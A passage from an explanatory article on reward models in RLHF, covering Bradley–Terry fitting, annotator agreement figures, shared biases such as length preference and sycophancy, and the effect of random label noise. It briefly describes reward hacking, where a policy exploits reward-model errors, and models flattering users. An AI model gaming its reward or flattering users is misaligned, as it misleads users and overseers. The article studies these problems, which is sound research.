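# Robustness of reward models to subjective and noisy human feedback in RLHF

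## How does a reward model learn from human comparisons?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits qualities that nobody can write as a formula, such as whether an answer is helpful, tactful or well put. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give each answer a numerical score. A training procedure then changes the language model so that its answers score higher. In reinforcement learning (RL) terms, the language model is the policy, which assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt.

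Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) traces the modern form of the method to 2017 experiments in which people chose between clips of software agents playing Atari games. Researchers began applying it to language models in 2019. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT set the standard recipe: instruction tuning on about 10,000 example answers, a reward model trained on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts, and RL on about 31,000 prompts.

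The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes human feedback as noisy, subjective and heterogeneous. Every later stage of training still depends on that feedback, so this section follows one comparison through the whole pipeline.

### From a choice to a label

Liu and colleagues take their running example from PRISM, a 2024 dataset of people's feedback on many language models. Someone asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. The short answer (A), from the older and smaller model Flan-T5-XXL, was "Jacob Zuma". The long answer (B), from GPT-4, was that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of the model's last update, that political positions change, and that it is good to check recent sources. The annotator preferred B.

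The comparison enters the training data as a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, the two answers, and a label marking B as preferred to A. The pair doesn't include the annotator's reason. The annotator probably chose B for its accuracy, since Zuma had left office in 2018, but B is also longer and more cautious, and a preference for either quality would have produced the same label. The strength of the preference is usually lost too. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, describes scales of five or eight points on which annotators mark how much better one answer is, and notes that developers commonly reduce these marks to a binary choice before training. The label also shows only that the annotator preferred B to A, not that B is a good answer.

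Developers accept these losses because comparing is so much easier than the alternative, which is to have people write ideal answers from scratch.

### From labels to a score

The reward model usually starts as a copy of the instruction-tuned language model, with a new output layer that produces one number instead of predicting the next word. The network condenses the prompt and response into a list of features (4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B, a small open model), and the new layer takes a weighted sum of them. That sum is the score, written r(x, y) for prompt x and response y.

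Nobody ever observes a true score, only choices, so training needs an assumption that links the two. Nearly all RLHF borrows it from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a judge prefers B to A depends on the difference between their scores:

P(B over A) = σ( r(x, B) − r(x, A) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to the label the annotator actually chose:

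loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) )

| Score gap in favour of the preferred answer | Predicted chance of that preference | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

Suppose that before training, the reward model scores A at 0.5 and B at −0.5, and the annotator chose B. The gap, B's score minus A's, is −1, so the model gives the annotator's choice a 27% probability and the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the weights to raise B's score relative to A's. The strength of the adjustment is proportional to the probability the model assigns to the opposite choice, which is 0.73 at a gap of −1, 0.27 at a gap of 1, and 0.05 at a gap of 3. Pairs whose labels strongly contradict the current scores therefore have the strongest effect, which is useful when the label is right but harmful when it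 is wrong.

The same weights score every other response, so training on this one pair also changes the scores of responses that have nothing to do with South African politics. Liu and colleagues point out that if training changed only the weighted sum, it would be an ordinary logistic regression on the differences in features between two answers. Features that recur in preferred answers gain weight, so if those answers tend to be longer, length gains weight even if no annotator cared about it. Lambert reports that developers usually make just one pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

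### What the fit takes for granted

Only the differences between scores are meaningful. Adding ten to every score would leave all the predicted choices unchanged, so a score of 3 is neither good nor bad in itself.

A more consequential assumption is that everybody shares one scale. The score depends on the prompt and the response, and the formula has no term for the person judging. Suppose 100 people compare A with B and 73 choose B. The best-fitting gap between their scores is about 1. The gap would be the same whether each person picks B 73% of the time or 73 people firmly want B and 27 firmly want A, even though these are very different populations to build a product for.

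The model also assumes that the rate of contrary labels depends only on the gap. A gap of 1 should produce the same share of contrary labels whether the answers are proofs or jokes, and whether the judge is a careful expert or a tired novice. The gaps must also add up. If C beats B by 1 and B beats A by 1, then C beats A by 2, and 88% of judges should prefer C to A. The model cannot represent a cycle in which most people prefer C to B, B to A, and A to C, though a group can easily produce one when its members rank the answers differently. Lambert regards the Bradley–Terry form as a useful approximation that often works well, which seems a fair description of its standing in practice.

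### From the score to a changed policy

With a reward model in hand, the obvious step is to look for the policy with the highest average score. Liu and colleagues warn that doing only this can lead the policy far from its starting point, towards responses that exploit weaknesses of the reward model. The standard objective therefore charges a price for moving away:

maximise, over policies π: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

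The average is over prompts and the responses π generates. The reference policy, π_ref, is normally the instruction-tuned model from which training began. KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and β sets the penalty per unit of divergence. A larger β keeps the policy closer to π_ref but leaves it less room to increase its score.

For a fixed reward model this objective has an exact solution. The new odds between any two answers are the old odds multiplied by e raised to the score gap divided by β:

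π(B) / π(A) = π_ref(B) / π_ref(A) × e^( (r(x, B) − r(x, A)) / β )

Suppose a policy initially gives A and B equally often, and B's reward is 1 higher than A's. With β at 1, the trained policy gives B over A 73% of the time, which matches the annotators' preferences. This rises to 88% with β at 0.5, and with β at 0.1 the odds in favour of B exceed 22,000 to one. The policy then almost always gives B, although about a quarter of annotators preferred A. This sharpening follows from the objective itself, so even a perfect optimiser would produce it.

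Optimisers differ in how they get there:

- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) samples responses, scores them, and raises the probability of those that beat an estimate of the expected score. It limits how much each update can change the policy.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. This removes the need for a separate model to estimate the expected score.
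- Best-of-n leaves the policy's weights alone. It samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest score.
- DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves, without a separate reward model.

DPO fits a reward model implicitly. Rearranging the exact solution above shows that β × log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) equals the score, up to a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. DPO puts that quantity into the Bradley–Terry loss in place of r, so it relies on the same labels and the same single scale for everyone.

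### Error, bias and disagreement

Labels can depart from a clean signal of quality in several ways, and the remedies have little in common.

Random labelling errors are mistakes whose direction doesn't depend on the features of the answers. A tired annotator might mean to choose the answer "Ramaphosa" but click "Zuma", and on another day the same slip could favour the other answer. These errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but they make each comparison less informative.

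Shared bias is an error that many annotators make in the same direction. Suppose two answers both name Ramaphosa, but one adds three sentences of padding. If most annotators mistake the padding for thoroughness, the labels favour length, and collecting more labels from similar people only strengthens the reward model's preference for longer answers. Besides verbosity, Lambert lists a preference for certain formatting, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth) and prefix bias, where the opening of a response has an outsized effect on the choice. Length and formatting biases are easier to detect and correct than the other two.

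People can disagree about which answer is better without either of them making an error. Suppose two people ask for the president's name, one to settle a quiz and the other for an article. Both see two correct answers, one of which includes advice about checking sources. The first person finds the advice tiresome and the second values it, so they give opposite labels. Cleaning the data cannot help because both labels are accurate. The data lacks information about who was asking and why.

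In the dataset all of these look alike: a prompt, two answers and a binary label.

### Where learned rewards survive in 2026

For tasks with answers that a program can check, developers have largely stopped using reward models fitted to human preferences. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that RL with verifiable rewards keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a test of correctness, such as whether the final answer matches or the code passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL training, advises making a task checkable whenever possible, because a program returns the same score every time at almost no cost, while a learned score is an approximation that can be wrong in some cases. According to *GLM-5* (2026), the developers of that large Chinese model even removed the KL penalty from its training on reasoning tasks to speed up improvement.

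This approach is harder to apply to open-ended conversation. For general chat, GLM-5's developers combine fixed rules with learned reward models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a reward model that reasons in text before judging but is still trained on preference pairs with a Bradley–Terry-style loss. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward comes from a conventional Bradley–Terry model fitted to annotators' choices. The team filters its preference pairs by differences in length and emoji count to keep the reward model from overfitting to such surface features.

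*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that its developers stopped using scalar reward models. For tasks that are hard to check, they use the policy itself as the judge, guided by written rubrics and a small set of human annotations. Anthropic still collects human preferences. Its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the paid workers who help improve its models, but does not explain how their choices are used in training.

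### The contention

A common view is that, when feedback is subjective, the reward model limits the quality of the result and the choice of RL algorithm matters much less, because PPO, GRPO and best-of-n get information about what people want only through the reward model's score. A more powerful optimiser can therefore only produce more of whatever the score measures.

Published work tends to stop short of claiming that the reward model matters more than the algorithm. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a broad survey, ties the effectiveness of RLHF closely to the accuracy and robustness of the reward model, but the algorithm could still matter just as much. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) attributes overoptimisation, the stage at which the score still rises while true quality falls, partly to reward models that give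 one confident number and ignore uncertainty in people's preferences. An earlier experiment cited in *AutoRule* (2025) provides more direct evidence. PPO with response length as its only reward performed about as well as PPO with a learned reward model. Both runs used the same optimiser, so the learned score apparently added little beyond response length.

A proper test would vary one part at a time, training policies with several optimisers against one reward model, then with one optimiser against several reward models. People or a much stronger judge would rate the results at equal KL divergence from the initial policy. The claim would gain support if changing the reward model changed quality a lot and changing the optimiser hardly changed it. It would lose support if a new optimiser restored quality with the same reward model; *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement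 Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes a remedy of that type. It would also lose support if reward models that predict human choices better failed to produce better policies.

If most annotators prefer padded answers, a reward model that fits their labels perfectly will reward padding. DPO, which has no separate reward model, will favor padding too, because the problem is in the labels. The reward model is the bottleneck only to the extent that a different one, fitted to the same human judgements, would have led to a better policy.

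## How often do annotators disagree, and where do they share the same bias?

A reward model can learn only what its labels contain, so it matters how often annotators disagree and how often they make the same mistakes. Researchers can easily measure disagreement by showing several annotators the same pair of responses and comparing their choices. Shared errors are harder to find because annotators who make the same mistake choose the same response.

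### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of pairs on which two annotators choose the same answer. It needs a baseline, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa (κ) supplies one:

κ = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two annotators would agree if each picked each option at their usual rate but ignored the answers. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. In the two invented projects below, two annotators each compare a longer answer with a shorter one 100 times.

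| | Balanced choices | Lopsided choices |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose the longer answer | 36 | 70 |
| Only the first annotator chooses it | 14 | 14 |
| Only the second annotator chooses it | 14 | 14 |
| Both choose the shorter answer | 36 | 2 |
| Raw agreement | 72% | 72% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 73% |
| κ | 0.44 | −0.04 |

In the balanced project, each annotator picks the longer answer half the time, so two annotators would agree on 50% of pairs by chance (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5). In the lopsided project, each picks it 84% of the time, which raises chance agreement to 73%.

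In a quality check for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of when chatbots should use remembered preferences, one annotator approved all 200 pairs and another approved 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, yet κ was 0, because an annotator who approves everything gives no evidence that they can spot exceptions.

The result also depends on how researchers record the choice. Preference datasets normally record whether the first or the second answer won, with the order shuffled. Each position then wins about half the time, so chance agreement is 50% and κ is twice the raw agreement minus 1. With choices recorded this way, the lopsided project would also have a κ of 0.44, and the annotators' shared preference for long answers would look like reliability.

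### The early figures

In OpenAI's first preference experiments with language models, labellers picked the best of four texts, so guessing would have given 25% agreement. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that labellers matched the researchers' choice 38% of the time for sentiment and 46% for summaries. Corrected for chance as above, agreement was about 0.17 and 0.28.

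The familiar figure of about 73% agreement comes from two later OpenAI papers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that labellers agreed with each other on 72% of the training comparisons. Researchers agreed with each other at about the same rate, 73% (±4 points). Agreement between labellers and researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. When researchers discussed the comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. Many of the disagreements may therefore have been oversights that discussion could correct, though discussion can also lead people to give up a minority view.

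*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group who had not taken the project's screening test agreed more often, 77.3% of the time.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, on about 320 comparisons that Anthropic suspected were a poor sample. Each comparison in the original data had only one annotator, so the data can't show how often crowdworkers agreed with each other. For *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues recruited 300 people to judge 1,000 of the pairs again, with three people judging each pair. Krippendorff's alpha, which extends the idea of κ to more than two raters, was only 0.25, and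 the new choices matched the original labels 59% of the time.

### Recent figures, and what moves them

Agreement has not risen much since. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 people with at least a master's degree compared long research reports, with three of them judging each of 5,651 pairs. Raw agreement was 71.4%, κ averaged 0.41, and all three judges agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. The choices were hard because the researchers had deliberately kept only the two best reports for each question. Comparisons probably also get harder as language models improve, since the answers get closer in quality.

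Agreement varies with the kind of question. In the same study, agreement was κ = 0.50 on law and regulation but 0.35 on the arts. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, reports 86% agreement on harmlessness but 70% on helpfulness. *HREF* (2024) reports average human agreement of 67% across 11 kinds of task, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3%. In *AttuneBench* (2026), three people who chose between replies in emotional conversations agreed 57.6% of the time on average, and two of them agreed with each other no more often than chance.

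Measured disagreement can also depend on whether annotators may declare a tie. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), annotators compared research ideas and could call a draw. They gave the same verdict only 44% of the time but picked opposite winners only 10% of the time, so most of their disagreements were between a winner and a tie. When developers force a choice, the labels don't distinguish near-ties like these from clear preferences.

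A very high agreement score may mean that the researchers removed disagreements. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) reports a weighted κ of 0.89 for NVIDIA's set of over 40,000 comparisons. Weighted κ penalises large disagreements more than small ones, here on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The team collected three to five judgements per pair, kept the three that agreed best, and dropped the pair if those three differed by more than 2 points.

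This filter guarantees much of the agreement. If one annotator chooses 2 and another chooses −1, their labels differ by 3 points and the filter removes their pair, so the only opposite labels left are slight preferences. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested whether strong preferences from some of the annotators predict the choice of another. When the others' preference was of medium or high strength, the remaining annotator took the same side 100% of the time, 3.65 percentage points more often than when it was weak. Because of the filter, the 100% is not evidence that people always agree in such cases.

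### Why people disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the judgements that such cleaning discards. They obtained the individual annotators' labels for two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each labelled by four annotators. HelpSteer2, the predecessor of HelpSteer3, has about 12,000 pairs, each labelled by three to five annotators. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless every annotator reported a tie or only a slight preference.

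By that count, annotators' preferences diverged in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Weighted κ was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues report 0.878 for HelpSteer2 after cleaning. The two HelpSteer2 figures are not strictly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues inferred preferences from separate ratings of each answer, but much of the gap must come from the cleaning. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, the disagreement was strong, meaning that each answer had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

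To find the causes, the team read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories. Three authors then labelled 50 more pairs from each. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Style: verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Style: format | 20% | 32% |
| Style: aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
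| Style: complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of capability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste or a prompt that left too much open. In the typical pair that divided annotators, both answers were reasonable, and sensible people could prefer either. When asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model gave 356 words of considerations and another said in 53 words that it depends. Another prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database. One model described itself as a server, while the other behaved like one and displayed a command line. Both responses fit the prompt, and even a careful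 annotator could not tell which one its writer had in mind. Errors in the answers played a part in at most a quarter of cases.

The authors inferred these causes from the texts, which is a weakness because most pairs of answers differ in length, and a careless click on such a pair would look just like a disagreement about verbosity. The three authors agreed only moderately on the causes, with κ just under 0.6. The mix of causes also depends on the prompts. Safety refusals caused 16% of the disagreements in one dataset and none in the other. Still, the study shows that most of these pairs gave people a real difference to disagree about, which weakens the case for any method that treats the minority label as a mistake. Standard reward models do this, and they score divisive pairs nearly as decisively as unanimous ones.

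Forcing annotators to choose one answer can also hide agreement. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians judged answers to 107 locally relevant prompts. Three people assessed each prompt and could accept as many of its three answers as they liked. The paper gives the example of Malaysia's independence date, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

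On 79% of the prompts, a majority of participants accepted more than one answer. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and random approvals at that rate would give the same result on about 80% of prompts, so the 79% figure does not by itself show widespread hidden consensus. Still, a label marking B as preferred to A often leaves open whether A was also acceptable.

### Do people agree with themselves?

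Asking the same person twice can show whether their preference is stable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this kind. Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one of which used stored facts about them. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

| Strength of the original preference | Same answer preferred again | Rate |
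|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Stronger preferences were more stable, but with so few comparisons, the 15-point gap has a margin of error of about 22 points. The scale also included "about the same", so some of the 24 changes may have been moves to a tie rather than reversals. Because stronger preferences seemed more stable, the researchers used only the "much better" judgements to build and test their reward model.

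Different annotators usually agree around 70% of the time, which is compatible with either a great deal of real disagreement or almost none. Suppose all annotators share one settled preference but report the opposite 20% of the time. Any two of them would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and each would repeat their own choice equally often. Separating real disagreement from noise would require repeat judgements and second opinions on the same pairs. If people agreed with themselves much more often than with others, the gap would reflect differences in taste.

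### Labels with no preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some labels record no settled preference. They start from the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave nearly random answers when survey interviewers repeated the same political question months later. Such people apparently had no opinion but answered anyway. Psychologists later showed that people often form a preference on the spot, based on whatever the question's wording brings to mind.

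The authors derive four types of label from this work. A non-attitude has no preference behind it, and developers should discard or downweight it. A constructed preference is real but depends on the context, so developers should ask better questions and use the answers cautiously. A measurement artefact comes from a confusing task or a misreading, which developers can fix. Only a genuine preference should count fully in training, and the question of how to respect people's differences makes sense only for this type. The authors think the field has spent years refining how it uses preferences without checking whether the labels it collected reflect any.

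In PRISM, the dataset behind the South African example, one annotator rated the same greeting in reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, an annotator rated one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a differently worded one at 0.

Among 683 pairs of near-identical PRISM exchanges that the same person had rated, 136 (20%) had inconsistent ratings, differing by 15 points or more. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs, but since the overall rate was 20%, most pairs must have come from more consistent annotators.

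The authors classified 25 of 44 inconsistencies (57%) as non-attitudes. They had selected all 44 cases because the ratings were inconsistent, so this result doesn't estimate how common non-attitudes are among labels in general. The classification is also partly circular, since the authors count an inconsistent rating of a bland exchange as a non-attitude because they see nothing in it to have a preference about.

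A person's ratings can vary more than their choices. Someone who scores the same greeting anywhere from 10 to 100 may still prefer a good answer to a bad one every time, and a reward model trained on preference pairs uses only the choice. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers can be easier than the tasks in Converse's surveys, and that clear differences in quality probably produce stable preferences.

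They also argue that inattention cannot fully explain the inconsistencies, because annotators who pass attention checks still show them. A more elaborate noise model would not be enough either, they say, because less consistent annotators differ systematically from the rest. The less consistent half of PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

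That last pattern may arise simply because people who rate nearly everything as very harmful have little room to contradict themselves. The paper leaves open whether filtering would improve a reward model. OpenAI's summarisation team had found that most of its attempts to filter labels made the reward model less accurate, and that dropping the workers with poorer agreement did not help.

The evidence so far therefore doesn't support the strong claim that a large share of preference labels reflect no underlying preference. The weaker claim that many labels are unstable looks right. The memory study used identical pairs, direct choices and people's own questions, which should all favour stable preferences, yet people didn't repeat almost a third of their choices.

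### Errors that annotators share

OpenAI divided InstructGPT's labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labellers in their training groups with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the group left out with 69.6%. Most of what the models learned was therefore common to the labellers, but the experiment doesn't show how much of it was shared good judgment and how much was shared error.

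High agreement doesn't show that judges are accurate, because judges with the same bias will agree more often. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, two AI judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, gave the same verdict 82% of the time, compared with 44% for people. The AI judges may be better, but they may also share biases. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) lists several biases that researchers have found in model judges, including favoring longer answers and text that the judge can easily predict.

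To expose a shared bias, researchers need an outside standard, such as a fact check, or pairs of answers that differ in only one feature. Human annotators seem fairly free of position bias, which is easy to test this way because the order of the answers has nothing to do with their quality. De Langis and colleagues found no tendency to choose the first or the second answer, and the average preference in HelpSteer3 was almost exactly zero.

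Length is a more serious candidate for a shared bias. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* describes an automatic search for features that predict people's choices in six widely used datasets. Five to ten concepts, such as a multi-paragraph response with headers, accounted for much of the preference signal. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, extended the method to seven datasets and again found that a small number of readable features explained most of the signal. These results show what annotators reward, but not that they are wrong to reward it, since a longer answer may well contain more of what the user needs.

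Length is another case where annotators share a bias but still often disagree. Zhang and colleagues note that labels favour long answers overall, yet verbosity was the most frequent cause of disagreement in both of their datasets. Suppose 70% of people prefer the longer of two otherwise equal answers. Two random annotators would agree only 58% of the time, but a reward model fitted to many such labels would learn to favour the longer answer in every pair. It would override the 30% who prefer brevity, and it would learn an error wherever people in the 70% mistook padding for substance. The PPO run with length as its only reward suggests that this bias can dominate what a policy learns.

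A preference for answers that agree with the user is harder to detect because it can produce opposite labels. For example, two annotators with opposing views on a tax may each prefer the answer that supports their own view. They share a bias, but their labels make them look like people with different tastes. Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote the user's side of each conversation and then judged the replies themselves, so the data contained no second opinion that might have revealed the problem. A clean test would keep the facts and answers fixed and change only the user's stated opinion. Excessive flattery has practical consequences, and in 2025 it led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o.

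However, annotators may not reward every attempt to please them. In the memory study, when researchers told the models to include personal details wherever possible, participants preferred the personalised answer 34.6% of the time and the plain one 49.3% of the time. Including personal details is not the same as agreeing with the user, though.

Annotators also tend to favour familiar wording. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier finding about base models, which are language models before any training on instructions or preferences. Annotators tend to prefer the response to which a base model gives the higher probability, even when both responses are equally correct. Matching the pairs on correctness rules out the possibility that people chose the more predictable text only because it was right more often.

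This "typicality bias" may not always be an error. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites research in which the quality of generated text fell at both very high and very low probabilities, so a dislike of very improbable text is often justified. The bias does harm where originality is the goal, as in fiction, and there it helps explain why models trained on preferences write so similarly.

Confident errors are the clearest case of bias, since nobody wants a wrong answer they mistake for a right one. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred replies with web addresses that did not work. A reward model trained on their choices had the same weakness. For a question about US presidential elections, it scored a polished answer with wrong numbers of electors much higher than an admission of ignorance. Anthropic's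 researchers wrote that example by hand, and it was unlike the model's training data, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

Reading habits may explain some of the bias annotators share. De Langis and colleagues blurred the text and tracked the mouse that participants used to reveal it. People skipped an average of 22 words in the answer they rejected and 16 in the one they chose, mostly towards the end. They often seem to have decided before they finished reading, so they could easily miss an error in the last few lines. Skimming did not make annotators disagree more, as one would expect if they all skim the same parts.

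Errors appear in 14% and 24% of the diverging pairs described above because one annotator noticed or minded something that another did not. When all the annotators miss an error, they agree, so the pair is not included in these figures.

### Why more annotators help with one problem only

Developers often try to improve labels by asking several people and taking the majority choice. Suppose each annotator independently picks the worse answer 20% of the time on ordinary pairs and 60% of the time on pairs where padding makes the worse answer look thorough. The table shows how often the majority chooses the worse answer.

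| Annotators per pair | Random errors (20% each) | Shared bias (60% each) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% |
| 3 | 10% | 65% |
| 9 | 2% | 73% |
| 101 | under 0.01% | 98% |

A larger panel outvotes random errors, but under a shared bias it makes the wrong verdict more certain.

In OpenAI's summarisation data, taking the most common choice of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Independent errors would produce a similar rise, from 72% to 78%, if labellers and researchers each strayed from a common verdict 17% of the time. The comparison would not reveal a bias that researchers and labellers shared, because the two groups would agree on the affected pairs.

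Collecting more preference pairs does not remove a bias that annotators share. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* explains that a bias toward familiar wording persists as the dataset grows, and that even a perfectly estimated preference reward can preserve it. Correcting a shared bias takes information that the annotators' choices do not contain, such as a fact check or a second version of the answer with the padding removed.

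## What does random labelling error do to a reward model, and can training correct it?

Random labelling errors are the easiest flaw in preference data to analyse, because they tend to cancel out over many comparisons. If every label is equally likely to be wrong, a simple calculation shows how much extra data is needed to compensate. Real errors are less evenly spread, and most of the proposed corrections are meant to handle this unevenness.

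### From flipped labels to smaller score gaps

Suppose that a share p of people truly prefer B to A, and that a slip reverses any label with probability e. A label in favour of B can arise in two ways: someone prefers B and records it correctly, or someone prefers A and slips. The observed share of labels for B is therefore

observed p = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

With p at 0.9 and e at 0.2, the observed share is 0.74. The reward model sees only the labels, so it fits the gap that corresponds to 74%, which is 1.05, instead of the 2.20 that corresponds to 90%. B still scores higher than A. Subtracting one half from both sides shows why:

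observed p − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

The more popular answer keeps its lead as long as e is below one half, but the lead is multiplied by 1 − 2e, which makes it smaller. The table shows the effect for several pairs when e is 0.2.

| True preference for B | Observed preference | True score gap | Fitted score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 73% | 64% | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
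| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |
| 100% | 80% | unlimited | 1.39 |

Small gaps shrink to about 60% of their size, while a gap of 4.60 shrinks to less than a third. Because the shrinkage is uneven, the gaps no longer add up. If C beats B by 1 and B beats A by 1, the noisy labels imply a gap of 0.57 for each pair but only 0.99 for C over A, where the Bradley–Terry model requires 1.14. A reward model can therefore fit the noisy labels only approximately, even if it could have fitted the clean ones exactly.

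If all gaps shrank by the same factor, the damage would be slight. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, and GRPO cancels their scale when it divides by the group's standard deviation. In the standard objective, halving every gap has the same effect as doubling β, so a developer can compensate by halving β.

### The price in extra comparisons

Random labelling error mostly increases the amount of data a reward model needs. If each label is flipped with probability e, the preferred response's lead shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e. Chance fluctuations shrink only with the square root of the number of comparisons, so detecting the smaller lead in a close pair takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons.

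| Error rate | Comparisons needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 45% | 100 times |

The factor is larger for clear pairs (about 6 when p is 0.9 and e is 0.2), but these need few comparisons to begin with.

Theoretical results for whole models have the same form. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proves that its corrected version of DPO falls short of the best policy by an amount of order √(d/n) / (1 − 2e), where d is the number of policy parameters, n the number of preference pairs and e the labelling error rate. Matching the shortfall with error-free labels therefore takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs. The proof assumes a simplified, log-linear policy.

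Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, find that the amount of data uncorrected training needs grows at least this fast when the examples are hard to separate. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B to recognise statements that express a given trait, with up to half of the labels flipped. The model stayed accurate at higher error rates for a trait whose positive and negative examples lay far apart in its internal representation than for one whose examples lay close together. An instruction-tuned version separated the examples better and tolerated more errors, while a smaller model did worse on both counts.

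The error rate in real preference data is hard to measure, but annotator agreement gives an upper bound. The usual agreement of about 72% would correspond to an error rate of 17% if people never truly disagreed, which would raise the data requirement 2.3 times. Much of the disagreement reflects real differences of opinion, so the rate of random errors is probably lower. At such rates a developer could compensate by buying more labels, provided that the errors were evenly spread and the reward model averaged over them.

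### Memorised errors and close pairs

The averaging can fail because most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so the correct labels that should offset a wrong one belong to other pairs that are only similar. A large network can memorise the wrong label by learning something specific to those two answers. The Bradley–Terry loss encourages this because it makes the strongest adjustments for labels that contradict the current scores. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes memorised errors as a main cause of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

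Direct measurements only partly support this account. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained a small reward model on 25 random subsets of each of two datasets, one of them PRISM. Each pair appeared in 20 of the 25 subsets. They compared how confidently the models predicted the annotator's choice when trained with and without that pair. A large difference means that the models had memorised the pair instead of learning a general rule that covers it.

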